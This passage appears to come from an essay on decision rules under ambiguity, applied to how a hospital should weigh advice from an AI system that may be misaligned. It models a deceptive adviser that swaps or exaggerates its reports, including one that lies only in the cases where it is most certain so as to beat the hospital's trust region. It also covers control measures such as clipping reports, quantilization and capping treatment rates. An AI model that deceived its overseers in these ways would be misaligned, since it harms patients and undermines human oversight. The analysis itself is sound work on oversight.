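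The unanimity rule, which Truman Bewley proposed in 1986, keeps the independence axiom but drops the requirement that a person can rank every pair of options. One policy beats another only if it does at least as well under every distribution in C. If no policy beats all the others, the principal can stay with the default unless another policy beats it. In the forecasting problem, any t up to 0.08 is at least as good as ignoring the adviser for every possible k. Anything below 0.04 is worse than 0.04 for every k, so the rule leaves the hospital with the range from 0.04 to 0.08 and no way to choose within it. Gilboa and Marinacci describe this approach as a plausible account of how organisations behave, though many theorists regard sticking to the status quo as less than rational.

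### Giving weight to the best case

Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 that a principal should look at both extremes and maximise

η × (worst-case payoff) + (1 − η) × (best-case payoff).

The weight η measures pessimism, and η = 1 gives the maxmin rule. With η = 3/4, the hospital's score for a positive t is 2(0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.36)t − t² = 0.24t − t², and the best choice is t = 0.12.

The rule is attractive because it lets a principal express how much downside they will accept for a given upside without inventing probabilities for everything in between. Fudenberg and Liang use it for this purpose. They note that Dworczak and Smolin's formula is similar in form, but its weight is the alignment probability, which evidence could in principle correct. Fudenberg and Liang's η expresses a preference, so testing could not show it to be wrong.

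The rule was hard to axiomatize. As Gilboa and Marinacci explain, Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci (2004) kept certainty-independence and dropped uncertainty aversion. To find the set C, they called one option unambiguously better than another if no hedge could reverse the preference, meaning that a person still prefers it after mixing both with any third option. They then proved that the person must value each option by a weighted sum of its worst and best expected payoffs over C, where the weight can differ between options with different kinds of ambiguity.

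Theorists call the special case with one constant weight α-MEU, where α is the weight written η above, not a measure of alignment. Jürgen Eichberger and colleagues later found that with finitely many states, the 2004 axioms allow a constant weight to be only 0 or 1. The forecasting problem helps show why. When the hospital follows the adviser with η = 3/4, it acts exactly as if the report were right 62% of the time. The range of 54% to 86% can't be recovered from such choices, so the set that fits them is narrower than the one the hospital had in mind.

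This is a serious problem for an economist who wants to infer beliefs from behaviour. It matters less to a principal who has derived the ambiguity set from evidence, because the set is then an input to the rule. Gilboa and Marinacci cite work by Wojciech Olszewski that also takes sets of lotteries as given and ranks them by a weighted sum of the worst and best lottery in each.

A more practical complaint is that the rule ignores every outcome between the worst and the best. Jobst, a decision theorist writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a safe strategy that always yields 1 and a risky one that yields between 0 and 2. A principal with η above 1/2 chooses the safe strategy, even if the risky one does better in all but one of thousands of scenarios. One remedy is to add the expected payoff as a third term. Alain Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Simon Grant (2007) gave axioms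 for such a rule, but the principal then also needs a prior.

### Minimax regret

Savage, the leading advocate of a single prior, also wrote about a rule that needs none. For each possible distribution, the principal compares a policy with the one that would have been best, had they known that distribution. The shortfall is the regret, and the principal chooses the policy d that minimises

max over P in C of [max over d′ of U(d′, P) − U(d, P)].

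In the forecasting problem, the best saving is k² and the actual saving is 2kt − t², so the regret is k² − 2kt + t² = (k − t)². The maximum regret is smallest when t is halfway between 0.04 and 0.36, at t = 0.20.

The rule suits a principal who must later justify the decision to people who know the outcome and would blame the principal as much for a missed benefit as for a loss. Maxmin does not protect against missed benefits. For example, a hospital that chooses t = 0.04 saves 0.0272 of a possible 0.1296 when k is 0.36.

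Jobst prefers regret to Hurwicz, arguing that regret takes account of all scenarios. This is only partly true, because each policy's score comes from the one scenario where its regret is largest. In Jobst's own example, the safe strategy's largest regret is 1, when the risky strategy would have yielded 2, and the risky strategy's largest regret is also 1, when it yields 0. The rule therefore ranks the two equally, however many scenarios favour the risky one.

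Regret also depends on which other options are available. Suppose the hospital can choose only t = 0.04 or t = 0.20, and that k is either 0.04 or 0.36. The largest regret is 0.0768 for t = 0.04 and 0.0256 for t = 0.20, so the hospital chooses 0.20. An insurer then offers a contract, as an alternative to using the adviser, that gains 0.1 if k is 0.04 and loses 0.1 if k is 0.36. Because the contract gains 0.1 if the adviser is poor, both values of t now have more regret in that case. The largest regret becomes 0.0984 for t = 0.04 and 0.124 for t = 0.20, and it is 0.204 for the contract. The hospital therefore turns down the contract but switches from 0.20 to 0.04.

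### The four answers compared

The table shows the results of the forecasting problem in thousandths. Ignoring the adviser gives a loss of 250, and the savings are relative to that.

| Rule | t | Saving if k = 0.04 | Saving if k = 0.36 | Average saving under the uniform priors | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 0.04 | 1.6 | 27.2 | 11.4 | 102.4 |
| Hurwicz, η = 3/4 | 0.12 | −4.8 | 72.0 | 24.6 | 57.6 |
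| Independent uniform priors | 0.1625 | −13.4 | 90.6 | 26.4 | 39.0 |
| Minimax regret | 0.20 | −24.0 | 104.0 | 25.0 | 25.6 |

A direct calculation confirms the first entry. If the hospital forecasts 0.54 and the report is right 54% of the time, the expected loss is 0.54 × 0.46² + 0.46 × 0.54² = 0.2484, which is 0.0016 below 0.25.

The most and least cautious answers differ by a factor of five. Maxmin is the only one of the four rules that can't leave the hospital worse off in expectation than ignoring the adviser, but it gives up a lot to guarantee this. Minimax regret, usually considered cautious, leads to the boldest forecast here because regret counts the large savings the hospital could miss. On average, it does only 1.4 thousandths worse than the choice that is best under the uniform priors.

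Under all four rules, the hospital should follow the adviser to some extent but move no further than 0.20, the distance that would be right for a fully aligned adviser with the weakest possible signal (q = 0.7). Gilboa and Marinacci recommend comparing rules in this way. A researcher can start from a Bayesian model, add ambiguity in several ways, and trust only the qualitative conclusions that hold under more than one of them.

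### Smooth ambiguity

Maxmin and Hurwicz make a sharp distinction between distributions inside the ambiguity set and those outside it. Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji (2005) proposed a rule for principals who think some distributions more plausible than others. The principal assigns a probability μ(P) to each distribution P and chooses the policy with the highest value of

Σ μ(P) × φ(U(d, P)),

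where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the principal is an ordinary Bayesian, because averaging over distributions and then over states is the same as using one combined distribution. If φ bends downwards, bad distributions count for more than their probability alone would justify. The probabilities μ then describe what the principal believes, and the shape of φ describes how much they dislike ambiguity.

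A common choice is φ(x) = −(1/a)e^(−ax), where a larger a means more aversion. Suppose the hospital gives probability 1/2 each to k = 0.04 and k = 0.36. With a close to zero, it chooses the average, t = 0.20, which is the Bayesian answer. As a rises, the bad case, k = 0.04, gets more weight in the average. At a = 14.3, that weight is 3/4 and the hospital chooses t = 0.12. As a grows without limit, t approaches 0.04, the maxmin answer, so the smooth rule covers the whole range between the Bayesian and worst-case answers.

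The rule is also easier to use in calculations, because a small change in a policy produces a small, smooth change in its value. But it requires a probability for every possible distribution. A hospital that cannot defend one probability for α will find it even harder to defend probabilities for all the ways that scans could relate to outcomes.

### Multiplier preferences

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a rule for principals who have a good model but suspect it is slightly wrong. The principal has a reference distribution Q and chooses the policy with the highest value of

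min over all P of [U(d, P) + θ × R(P‖Q)],

where R is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q. No distribution is ruled out unless its divergence is infinite, but the further it lies from the reference, the larger the amount added to its payoff and the less likely it is to be the minimum. A large θ expresses confidence in the reference.

In the earlier case, 70% of the patients a system selected at its training hospital benefited, so the payoff per treated patient was +0.4. With θ = 2, the sum of payoff and penalty is lowest at a success rate of about 46%. The payoff there is −0.08 and the penalty is 2 × 0.122, or about 0.25. The total is about +0.17, so the hospital uses the system. It would break even at a θ of about 1.18. A fixed radius, by contrast, gives full weight to a distribution just inside the limit and ignores one just outside.

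Maxmin and multiplier preferences belong to a larger family, called variational preferences, in which the penalty can be any convex function of P. Maxmin is the case where the penalty is zero inside C and infinite outside it. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini (2006) showed that what distinguishes the family is a weaker form of certainty-independence, which allows a person's ranking to change with the size of the stakes. If every success and failure counted for 2 points instead of 1, the break-even θ would double to 2.36, and the hospital with θ = 2 would reject the system. Doubling the stakes can't change a maxmin choice, because it doubles the worst case of every option. People who gamble small sums on a model they would not trust with their savings behave more like the hospital with θ = 2.

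A principal can combine a penalty on departures from a model with smooth aversion to ambiguity. Hansen and Miao (2018) construct preferences over time that allow for both in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*.

### Can a prior carry the caution?

Bayesians can reply that other decision rules are unnecessary, because a hospital that fears its adviser is poor should give that possibility a higher probability. Each answer in the table is the best choice under some prior. A hospital certain that k is 0.04 would choose t = 0.04. One that gives k = 0.04 a probability of 3/4 and k = 0.36 a probability of 1/4 would choose 0.12, and one that gives them equal probability would choose 0.20. An observer who saw only the forecast could not tell a cautious Bayesian from someone using another rule.

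This works for one decision at a time. A hospital certain that k is 0.04 is cautious about following the adviser but reckless about betting against it. It would pay up to 46 cents for bet B, which pays $1 if the report is wrong, even though the bet may be worth only 14 cents. A maxmin principal would pay at most 14 cents for bet B and at most 54 cents for the opposite bet. No single prior yields both prices, because a Bayesian's prices for the two bets must add up to $1. A principal who wants to be cautious in both directions therefore needs more than a choice of prior.

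The other difficulty is choosing a prior. Gilboa and Marinacci describe a 70-year-old smoker, John, who enters his medical details into five online calculators to learn his ten-year risk of heart disease. The answers range from 25% to 53%. Savage's axioms imply that John should have a probability, but not which one. Gilboa and Marinacci ask whether it is rational to base important decisions on arbitrarily chosen beliefs.

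Treating all possibilities as equally likely gives different answers depending on how one lists them, so it doesn't solve the problem. A hospital that tries to express ignorance about an adviser by spreading its probability evenly over α and q chooses t = 0.1625. For the same adviser, it chooses t = 0.20 if it instead spreads its probability evenly over the accuracy of the report, from 54% to 86%. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, critics of the ambiguity literature, accept part of this point in *Rejoinder* (2009), where they grant that Bayesian methods do not answer basic questions such as what makes beliefs reasonable.

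The same dispute arises over objectives. *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment*, a post by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers an AI system that may have the wrong utility function. Giving the system a probability distribution over utility functions leaves a similar problem, because someone has to get the distribution right. The author prefers to assume an adversary with limited power to mislead the system about which actions are good. One defence is quantilization, in which the system picks at random from, for example, the best-looking 10% of ordinary actions. If one ordinary action in 10,000 is disastrous, an adversary could make a system that always takes the best-looking action pick it every time, but quantilization limits the chance to 1 in 1,000.

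A commenter on the post doubts that the right class of adversaries is any easier to describe than the right class of utility functions. The same doubt applies to ambiguity sets in general. Even if the hospital uses only a range for α, somebody has to choose where the range ends. Another commenter points out that the risks accumulate over a long series of decisions. If each decision carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, 100 decisions carry a risk of almost 10%.

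### One remote possibility

Maxmin is especially sensitive to that choice. Suppose a member of staff argues that α might be as low as 0.5, and nobody can quite rule it out. The lowest value of k falls from 0.04 to 0, and a hospital using maxmin ignores the adviser. Under the other rules, t falls less. It drops from 0.12 to 0.09 with Hurwicz weights, from 0.20 to 0.18 under minimax regret, and from 0.1625 to 0.13 with uniform priors over the wider range. If the hospital instead gave the new values very little prior probability, t would hardly move.

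This seems the most damaging objection to maxmin as a general rule. The hospital can leave some conceivable values out of the set, but then it has to judge which possibilities are too implausible to count, and maxmin was supposed to avoid that kind of judgement. Smooth and multiplier preferences handle the problem better because they give remote possibilities less influence without excluding them.

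The objection is weaker when the harm is irreversible. A Bayesian deals with such harm by assigning it a very large loss. Suppose using a system gains 1 if all goes well and loses 1,000 in a disaster. The break-even probability of disaster is 1 in 1,001. A principal who puts the probability at 0.05% expects a gain of about 0.5 and uses the system, while one who puts it at 0.2% expects a loss of about 1 and doesn't. Evidence about a new system will rarely distinguish between those two figures, so the decision depends on the prior, and the principal will have no second chance if the prior is wrong. A policy that caps the loss at a tolerable level doesn't depend on either figure. Many people would accept a lower average gain for such a policy.

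### Refusing free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein mainly object that aversion to ambiguity leads to choices that almost any economist would call irrational. One of their arguments can be applied to Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A maxmin principal bets on red or black and wins $100 if the ball drawn is either that color or yellow. A bet on black wins with probability exactly 2/3 and is worth about $67, while a bet on red has a guaranteed value of about $33, so the principal plans to bet on black.

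Now suppose the principal can learn, before betting, whether the ball is yellow. If it is not, the principal updates every distribution in the set by Bayes's rule. The probability of red then lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black between 0 and 2/3. The guaranteed value is $33 for red and $0 for black, so the principal switches to red. A principal who foresees this knows that accepting the information means ending up with "red or yellow" instead of "black or yellow", and would pay up to about $33 not to be told. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that a statistician should be embarrassed to refuse free data.

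The example depends on the principal's updating rule and inability to commit to the original plan. Other ways of updating remove the aversion to information but create different inconsistencies over time. A principal who can fix the policy in advance, as a hospital can when it writes a protocol, avoids the problem in the example. Gilboa and Marinacci answer more broadly that admitting ignorance is more rational than pretending to know what nobody can know. That is a good reason to doubt the prior, but it doesn't explain why the principal should pay to avoid information.

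Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer an explanation of why people avoid ambiguous bets, and it is directly relevant to AI systems. In everyday life, the person who offers a bet often knows more about it or can influence the odds, so it is sensible to be wary of unknown odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people who make Ellsberg's choices carry this habit into a laboratory where nobody is manipulating the urn.

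By that account, the critics' case against ambiguity aversion is much stronger for the hospital's data than for the system's objective. The relation between scans and outcomes is like the urn, since nobody arranges it to make the hospital lose, while a misaligned system that chooses which patients to treat, or what to report, is more like the person offering the bet. A hospital could reasonably use a prior for the data and a worst case for the system's conduct. Jobst likewise suggests that different kinds of ambiguity may call for different degrees of caution.

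## Acting on a system's advice when its motives are in doubt

Dworczak and Smolin study a principal who uses a prior for the data and a worst case for the system's conduct. An adviser, which could be an AI system, examines a case and reports how likely each state of the world is. The principal makes the final decision and may have evidence the adviser hasn't seen, so a policy gives an action for every combination of report and private evidence. When α is known, the principal ranks policies by the formula given earlier, which is α times the payoff under truthful reports plus (1 − α) times the payoff under the worst possible reports.

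### A fully informed adviser

This illustrative example does not come from the paper. A treatment is equally likely to work or fail for a patient, and the adviser always knows which. The hospital forecasts the outcome under squared loss, as in the earlier forecasting problem. The alignment probability is 0.8.

An aligned adviser reports 1 if the treatment will work and 0 if it won't. Suppose the hospital forecasts x after a report of 1 and 1 − x after a report of 0, where x is at least 1/2. A true report leads to a loss of (1 − x)². A misaligned adviser does most damage by reporting the opposite of the truth, which leads to a loss of x². The expected loss is

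0.8(1 − x)² + 0.2x².

The slope of the expected loss is 2x − 1.6, so the loss is smallest at x = 0.8. The hospital should read a report of 1 as 0.8 and a report of 0 as 0.2. Its expected loss is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If it ignored the adviser and always forecast 1/2, it would lose 0.25. If it trusted the adviser completely, it would lose nothing on true reports and 1 on false ones, or 0.20 on average.

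For any α above 1/2, the same steps give x = α. Complete trust is best only when α is exactly 1, because forecasting slightly below certainty barely increases the loss when the report is true. Forecasting 0.99 instead of 1 adds 0.0001 to the loss when the report is true and removes 0.0199 when it is false.

### Why extreme reports count for less

Most advisers are less certain than this one. Suppose the adviser's honest reports are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are accurate, so that the treatment works for 30% of patients with an honest report of 0.3. The hospital now has to decide how to respond to each possible report.

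A misaligned adviser can send any report, so it can get any forecast that the hospital is willing to make. If some report would lead the hospital to forecast 0.95, the adviser can get that forecast for any patient. The damage it can do therefore depends only on which forecasts are available, and the hospital can match reports to forecasts in whatever way works best for honest reports. If a report is itself an available forecast, the hospital should adopt it. Otherwise, the hospital should use the available forecast that does the least harm if the report is true. The trust region is the set of reports that the hospital takes at face value.

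In this example, the trust region should have no gaps. The most harmful forecast is the highest one available when a patient will probably not benefit, and the lowest when the patient probably will. A misaligned adviser has no reason to give a forecast in between, so the hospital can accept moderate forecasts at no extra risk.

The ends of the region involve a trade-off. Raising the top from 0.70 to 0.75 improves the forecasts after honest reports above 0.70, but every upward lie now takes the forecast to 0.75. As the top rises, fewer honest reports lie above it, while the upward lies are as common as ever. The best top, h, satisfies

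α(1 − h)²/2 = (1 − α)(h/2 − 1/8).

The left side measures how far h is below the honest reports above it, and the right side measures how far h exceeds the true chances of patients whose prospects the misaligned adviser exaggerates. With α = 0.8, h is about 0.67 and, by symmetry, the bottom of the region is about 0.33. The hospital accepts a report of 0.6 unchanged but treats a report of 0.95 as 0.67.

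This policy guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.225, compared with 0.25 if the hospital ignores the adviser. If the hospital trusts the adviser completely, the expected loss could reach 0.283. The region is narrower than the 0.2 to 0.8 of the fully informed case, even though α is the same, because claims of certainty are more suspect from an adviser that seldom has grounds for them.

### Measuring the nearest safe belief

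With more than two states, it is less obvious which trusted belief is closest to a report outside the region. Dworczak and Smolin measure closeness by Bregman distance, which is the payoff a principal loses by acting on the wrong belief. If m is the right belief and the principal acts on m′ instead, the distance is

(best expected payoff at m) − (expected payoff at m of the action that is best for m′).

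For squared loss, the distance between two beliefs with means m and m′ is (m − m′)². In other problems the distance can depend on direction, because treating a probably healthy patient as sick may do more harm than treating a probably sick patient as healthy. The principal interprets an untrusted report as the trusted belief closest to it, while a misaligned adviser looks for the trusted belief farthest from what its own information supports.

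Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal policy is equivalent to a trust-region policy whose region is connected. Even so, a principal might trust two reports about three possible diseases but not a report halfway between them, because the halfway report could give a misaligned adviser a more harmful option than either of the others. Dworczak and Smolin don't expect a tractable description of the region in general and leave methods for computing it to future work. This limits the result's practical use for now, since many medical questions have more than two possible answers.

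### Proving that no policy does better

The calculation for the fully informed adviser covered only policies that treat the two reports symmetrically. A cleverer policy might do better, and the hospital can't check every possible policy one by one.

The hospital can keep its expected loss to at most 0.16, whatever a misaligned adviser does, by reading a report of 0 as a forecast of 0.2 and a report of 1 as a forecast of 0.8. No policy can guarantee a lower loss, because any guarantee must cover the case where a misaligned adviser always lies. Even if the hospital knew that a misaligned adviser would always lie, a report of 1 would be true with probability 0.8, so the best forecast would be 0.8 and the expected loss would be 0.16.

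The policy and the lying strategy form a saddle point, meaning that no other policy does better against this lying strategy and no other reporting strategy does more damage to this policy. Proving both claims is enough to show that the policy is optimal.

The minimax theorem gives conditions under which a saddle point exists. In a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, the side that moves second usually has an advantage because it can react. Under suitable conditions, this advantage disappears if both sides can randomise. The principal can then guarantee as much by announcing a policy first as they would get if the misaligned adviser had to announce its reporting strategy first. Dworczak and Smolin apply Maurice Sion's 1958 version of the theorem to problems with finitely many reports and kinds of private evidence. In other problems, they can still use a saddle point as proof,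 but they have to construct it.

The adversarial strategy is subtler when reports are graded. The hospital responds the same way to every report above 0.67, so a misaligned adviser gains nothing by choosing one over another. But the certificate works only if each of these reports justifies a forecast of 0.67 once the hospital allows for lies, so the misaligned adviser must send the higher reports more often. Under one strategy that works at α = 0.8, about 6% of reports of 0.70 and about 43% of reports of 0.99 come from a misaligned adviser.

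Dworczak and Smolin conclude that the principal gains nothing by committing to a plan in advance. A doctor who expected this pattern of lies would choose the right forecast after each report, even without a protocol to enforce it. The earlier problem of a worst-case principal who gives something up to remain ignorant doesn't arise either, because a single belief about the adviser justifies both the plan and every step in it.

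However, the doctor has to hold that belief and reason from it correctly. Dworczak and Smolin recommend fixing rules in advance rather than deciding case by case whether to trust the system. They cite a study of mammogram readers in which incorrect AI suggestions made even experienced radiologists less accurate. A written protocol may help a tired doctor, even though it would add nothing for an ideal reasoner.

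### How much alignment is enough

The fully informed adviser became useful as soon as α passed 1/2. Dworczak and Smolin show that an α above 1/2 is enough whenever any change in the principal's belief changes the principal's best response. They define the minimal viable alignment as the highest α at which a misaligned adviser can make the reports worthless, and they derive it for advisers with finitely many possible signals.

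Reports are worthless only if each one is equally common in every state, so the misaligned adviser must offset the pattern in the honest reports to make them worthless. When honest reports help to distinguish two states, some reports are more common in one state than in the other. The misaligned adviser has only the same signals, so the sizes of these differences, added up over all reports, can't be greater for its reports than for honest ones. If α is above 1/2, honest reports also make up the larger share, so the misaligned adviser can't cancel them. For example, with a fully informed adviser and α = 0.6, the hospital hears "it will work" in at least 60% of the cases where the treatment works and at most 40% of those where it fails.

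With two states, the limit of 1/2 is tight. Suppose α is 0.4 and the misaligned adviser lies 5/6 of the time. The hospital hears that the treatment will work in 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5 of cases when it does work, and in 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5 of cases when it doesn't, so the report is uninformative. The misaligned adviser has to tell the truth occasionally because, if it always lied, reports would be wrong 60% of the time and a hospital that knew this could benefit by reversing them.

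With more states, the threshold can be much lower, because lies have to be spread over more wrong answers. Suppose a patient has one of three diseases, and the adviser knows which. Its reports are worthless only if the chance that it names a given disease is the same whatever the patient has. An aligned adviser always names pneumonia for a pneumonia patient, so the hospital hears "pneumonia" in at least a share α of those cases. For the reports to be worthless, it must hear "pneumonia" in at least a share α of all other cases too. The same goes for the other two diseases. The three shares can't add up to more than 1, so α can't be above 1/3. With N diseases, the limit is 1/N.

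The low threshold depends on the adviser having rich information. If a system can only report "normal" or "abnormal", its threshold is 1/2 even if there are 100 diseases. Dworczak and Smolin also show that every threshold between 1/N and 1/2 is possible. In one of their examples, it stays at 1/2 however many states there are, because each honest belief has an equally common opposite that a misaligned adviser can report instead.

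Passing the threshold may not bring much benefit either. Suppose the three diseases are equally likely, α is 0.4, and the hospital's loss is the sum of its squared errors over the three. Ignoring the adviser gives a loss of 0.667. The best policy assigns a 40% probability to the disease the adviser names and 30% to each of the others, which guarantees a loss of 0.660, an improvement few hospitals would pay for.

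### Two actions make trust all-or-nothing

The threshold of 1/2 does not carry over to a principal who has only two actions and no private evidence. Let G be the average gain per patient from treating exactly those patients for whom the adviser's evidence favours treatment, and L the average loss from treating exactly the others. Suppose the hospital treats with probability x after a favourable report and with a lower probability y after an unfavourable one. A misaligned adviser swaps the reports, so the guaranteed payoff is

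x[αG − (1 − α)L] − y[αL − (1 − α)G].

Halving x halves both the possible benefit and the possible harm from favourable reports. With squared loss, partial trust was worthwhile because a small step back from complete trust gave up very little of the benefit, but here it gives up a proportional share. If both brackets are positive, the hospital should trust the adviser completely, setting x = 1 and y = 0. If either is negative, it should ignore the adviser by making x and y equal. Trust is therefore best only when α exceeds the larger of L and G, divided by L + G.

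For the hospital with 900 patients and a fully informed system, G is 4/9 and L is 5/9, so α has to exceed 5/9, or about 0.56. At an α of 0.54, the system is more likely than not to be aligned, but the hospital should still ignore it. If each failed treatment cost 3 points instead of 1, α would have to exceed 15/19, or about 0.79.

In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the best policy moves from full trust to full distrust in steps. As the weight on the worst case grows, the principal switches some subgroups of patients to a hedged policy before others. The change is more gradual in Dworczak and Smolin's model because the doctor has private evidence. Even with only two actions, she can vary how much of her own evidence she requires before taking one of them.

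### A doctor and an imaging system

Dworczak and Smolin illustrate this with a doctor who must decide whether to order further tests for a patient who is equally likely to be sick or healthy. The doctor has evidence from an interview, and an AI system has evidence from a scan. The probability of sickness based on either source alone is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the two sources are independent given the patient's true condition. The doctor scores r for testing a sick patient, 1 for not testing a healthy one, and 0 for a mistake, where r is at least 1.

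If r = 1 and α is above 1/2, the lowest report that the doctor takes at face value is

[√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / 2α,

and the highest is 1 minus this. At α = 0.8, the region is again 0.33 to 0.67. The match with the forecasting example is exact. Across the doctor's possible private evidence, the average cost of relying on the wrong AI report is the square of the error.

The table gives the guaranteed share of correct decisions. The percentages follow from the paper's set-up, though the paper does not state them. The doctor alone is right 75% of the time, and a system that was certain to be aligned would raise this to 83.3%.

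| α | Trust region | Guaranteed accuracy with the trust region | Guaranteed accuracy if the doctor takes every report at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 only | 75.0% | 54.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 75.3% | 60.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 77.5% | 71.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 79.7% | 77.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 82.8% | 82.8% |

Taking every report at face value has a worse guarantee than switching the system off, unless α is above 6/7. The trust region never does worse than the doctor alone, though at α = 0.6 it adds only 0.3 percentage points.

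The policy also prevents the system from settling a case by itself. At α = 0.8, the doctor treats a report of 0.99 as 0.67 and orders tests only if her own evidence puts the chance of sickness at 33% or more. Dworczak and Smolin note that hospitals mostly use imaging AI similarly, as a second reader or to decide which scans are urgent. That fits the theory, but hospitals could be doing this simply because they doubt the systems' accuracy.

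When missing a sick patient is worse than ordering an unnecessary test (r above 1), the trust region moves up slightly, so the doctor becomes readier to believe high reports and more sceptical of low ones. With α = 0.8, raising r from 1 to 10 shifts the region from 0.326–0.674 to about 0.329–0.679. The stakes have a much larger effect on how the doctor acts on her combined evidence, since at r = 10 she should order tests when the chance of sickness is only 1 in 11. The paper's payoff formula for this example appears to contain a misprint. When r = 1 and the system knows the patient is healthy, the formula gives the doctor 0, but the stated scores give 1. The formula for the trust region is correct.

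### When the assumptions are wrong

The guarantee depends on α. Suppose the hospital with the fully informed adviser assumes α = 0.8 and reads the reports as 0.2 and 0.8. If the true value is a, the hospital's expected loss can reach 0.64 − 0.6a, which is below the 0.25 it would get by ignoring the adviser only if a is above 0.65. For any assumed α in this example, the break-even value is halfway between 1/2 and that α. The policy therefore tolerates a moderate mistake, but a hospital that assumed 0.9 when the truth was 0.65 would have done better to ignore the adviser.

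The model also assumes that alignment is unrelated to the case at hand. But a system might be honest about most patients and lie only when it has the strongest evidence. Suppose honest reports are spread evenly, as before, and the system lies in the 20% of cases where it is most certain. It is still aligned in 80% of cases, and the hospital still uses the region from 0.33 to 0.67. But the expected loss is now about 0.252 instead of the guaranteed 0.225, slightly worse than having no adviser. This seems to me a more serious weakness than an error in α, because the overall rate of honest reports would still match what the hospital expected.

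Errors about the signals can do as much harm. Suppose the hospital believes the adviser is fully informed, but the adviser's signal is right only 70% of the time. With α = 0.8 and a misaligned adviser that reverses its signal, reports are right 62% of the time. If the hospital reads them as probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, its expected loss is 0.62 × 0.04 + 0.38 × 0.64 = 0.268, again worse than ignoring the adviser. A hospital that knew the true accuracy would read the reports as 0.38 and 0.62 and have an expected loss of about 0.236.

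Clipping extreme reports doesn't protect against honest mistakes of moderate size. The misinformed system from the earlier example might report a 2/3 chance of success for carriers of the blood marker, when the true figure in this hospital is 2/9. A trust region from 0.3 to 0.7 would leave that report unchanged. The trust region limits what a misaligned adviser can do when the hospital already knows what its reports would mean if they were honest, so the hospital has to check separately that honest reports are accurate for its own patients.

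The last assumption is that the adviser doesn't have access to the principal's private evidence. A misaligned system that had access to the doctor's opinion could lie only about the patients she was undecided about. In the imaging example with α = 0.8, this lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because the system's lies were already doing nearly as much harm as they could.

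Keeping the doctor's evidence independent of the system's matters much more. If she sees the report first and lets it replace her own judgement, her guaranteed accuracy at α = 0.8 falls to 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65%, ten points below her accuracy alone. A hospital can reduce this risk by having doctors record their own estimates before they see the system's report.

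## Limiting what the system sees and how often it acts

A trust region depends on the hospital's figure for α and its knowledge of what honest reports are worth. With a new system, the hospital may have neither. It may also want the system to choose the patients itself, because no doctor has time to go through 900 files. Fudenberg and Liang deal with this case in *Friend or Foe*. In their model, the hospital decides in advance what the system will see and how many patients it will treat, without trying to find out the system's objective. It judges each arrangement by the best and worst outcomes that could result.

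### The model and its two controls

The model has changed a good deal since 2025, and what follows is the version of June 2026. Patients fall into groups, such as age bands, and the hospital knows the size and the base rate of each group. The scores are the same as before. The hospital doesn't know how anything else about a patient, such as a scan or a genetic marker, relates to success within a group. It has two controls for each group:

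- Success-probability bounds. The hospital picks inputs with the lower and upper bounds it wants. Bounds of 0 and 1 leave the inputs unrestricted, and bounds equal to the base rate make them useless.
- A treatment rate. The hospital fixes the exact share of the group that the system must treat.

Events then follow in this order:

1. The hospital commits to its bounds and rates.
2. Nature picks the true relation between inputs and success from all those that match the base rates and respect the bounds.
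3. The system, which knows this relation, chooses the patients and fills each group's rate exactly.
4. The hospital treats the patients on the list.

In the best case, the system is aligned and the relation is the one that helps it most. In the worst case, the system is hostile and the relation is the one that lets it do the most harm. The hospital ranks its options by the Hurwicz rule, with weight η on the worst case and 1 − η on the best. A principal can also treat the two unknowns, the system's objective and the relation, separately.

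In an April 2026 draft, Fudenberg and Liang describe this as designing an ambiguity set. In most of the theory so far, the principal's ignorance was a given, but here the hospital's choice of inputs determines which relations Nature can pick from.

The treatment rate is practical to use because a hospital can count how many patients the system chose, even when it cannot check why the system chose a particular patient. US regulators who enforce employment and fair-lending rules similarly use selection and approval rates by group to decide which cases to examine more closely. In a 2021 model by Alexander Frankel, a firm likewise caps the share of applicants that a hiring manager may accept and lets the manager choose which ones.

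### Why a limit on numbers doesn't improve the trade-off

Suppose the 900 patients with a base rate of 4/9 are the hospital's patients aged 18 to 39. Treatment would help 400 of them and harm 500, so the default is to treat no one. The inputs are unrestricted, so they might identify every patient whom treatment would help.

If the hospital gives the system n places, and n is no more than 400, an aligned system fills them all with patients who benefit, for a payoff of +n, and a misaligned one fills them all with patients who come to harm, for a payoff of −n. Beyond 400 places, the aligned system runs out of patients who benefit, and its payoff falls. The misaligned system's payoff keeps falling until 500 places and then rises, but never by enough to make the extra places worthwhile.

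The same holds where treatment usually works. For 900 patients aged 40 to 75 with a base rate of 7/10, treating everyone yields 630 − 270 = +360. Treating everyone is therefore the default, and a system can change the result only by leaving patients out. It gains a point for each patient left out whom treatment would have harmed and loses a point for each who would have benefited.

The hospital therefore values n places, or n exclusions, at

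(1 − η)n − ηn = (1 − 2η)n.

If η is above 1/2, this is negative for every n and the hospital should give the system no discretion. If η is below 1/2, the hospital should give it as much discretion as an aligned system could use. With η = 5/8 and r = 4/9, the value for the younger group is −100 points, or −1/9 per patient. Cutting the 400 places to 40 reduces the loss to 10 points but can't turn it into a gain.

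Fudenberg and Liang express this with the risk-reward frontier, the set of worst-case and best-case payoff pairs where the hospital can't improve one payoff without worsening the other. With unrestricted inputs, the frontier is a straight line with a slope of −1, however many groups there are. Setting a treatment rate still helps because it limits the total loss. A misaligned system that could choose how many patients to treat would treat all 500 whom treatment would harm, making the worst case −500 instead of −400.

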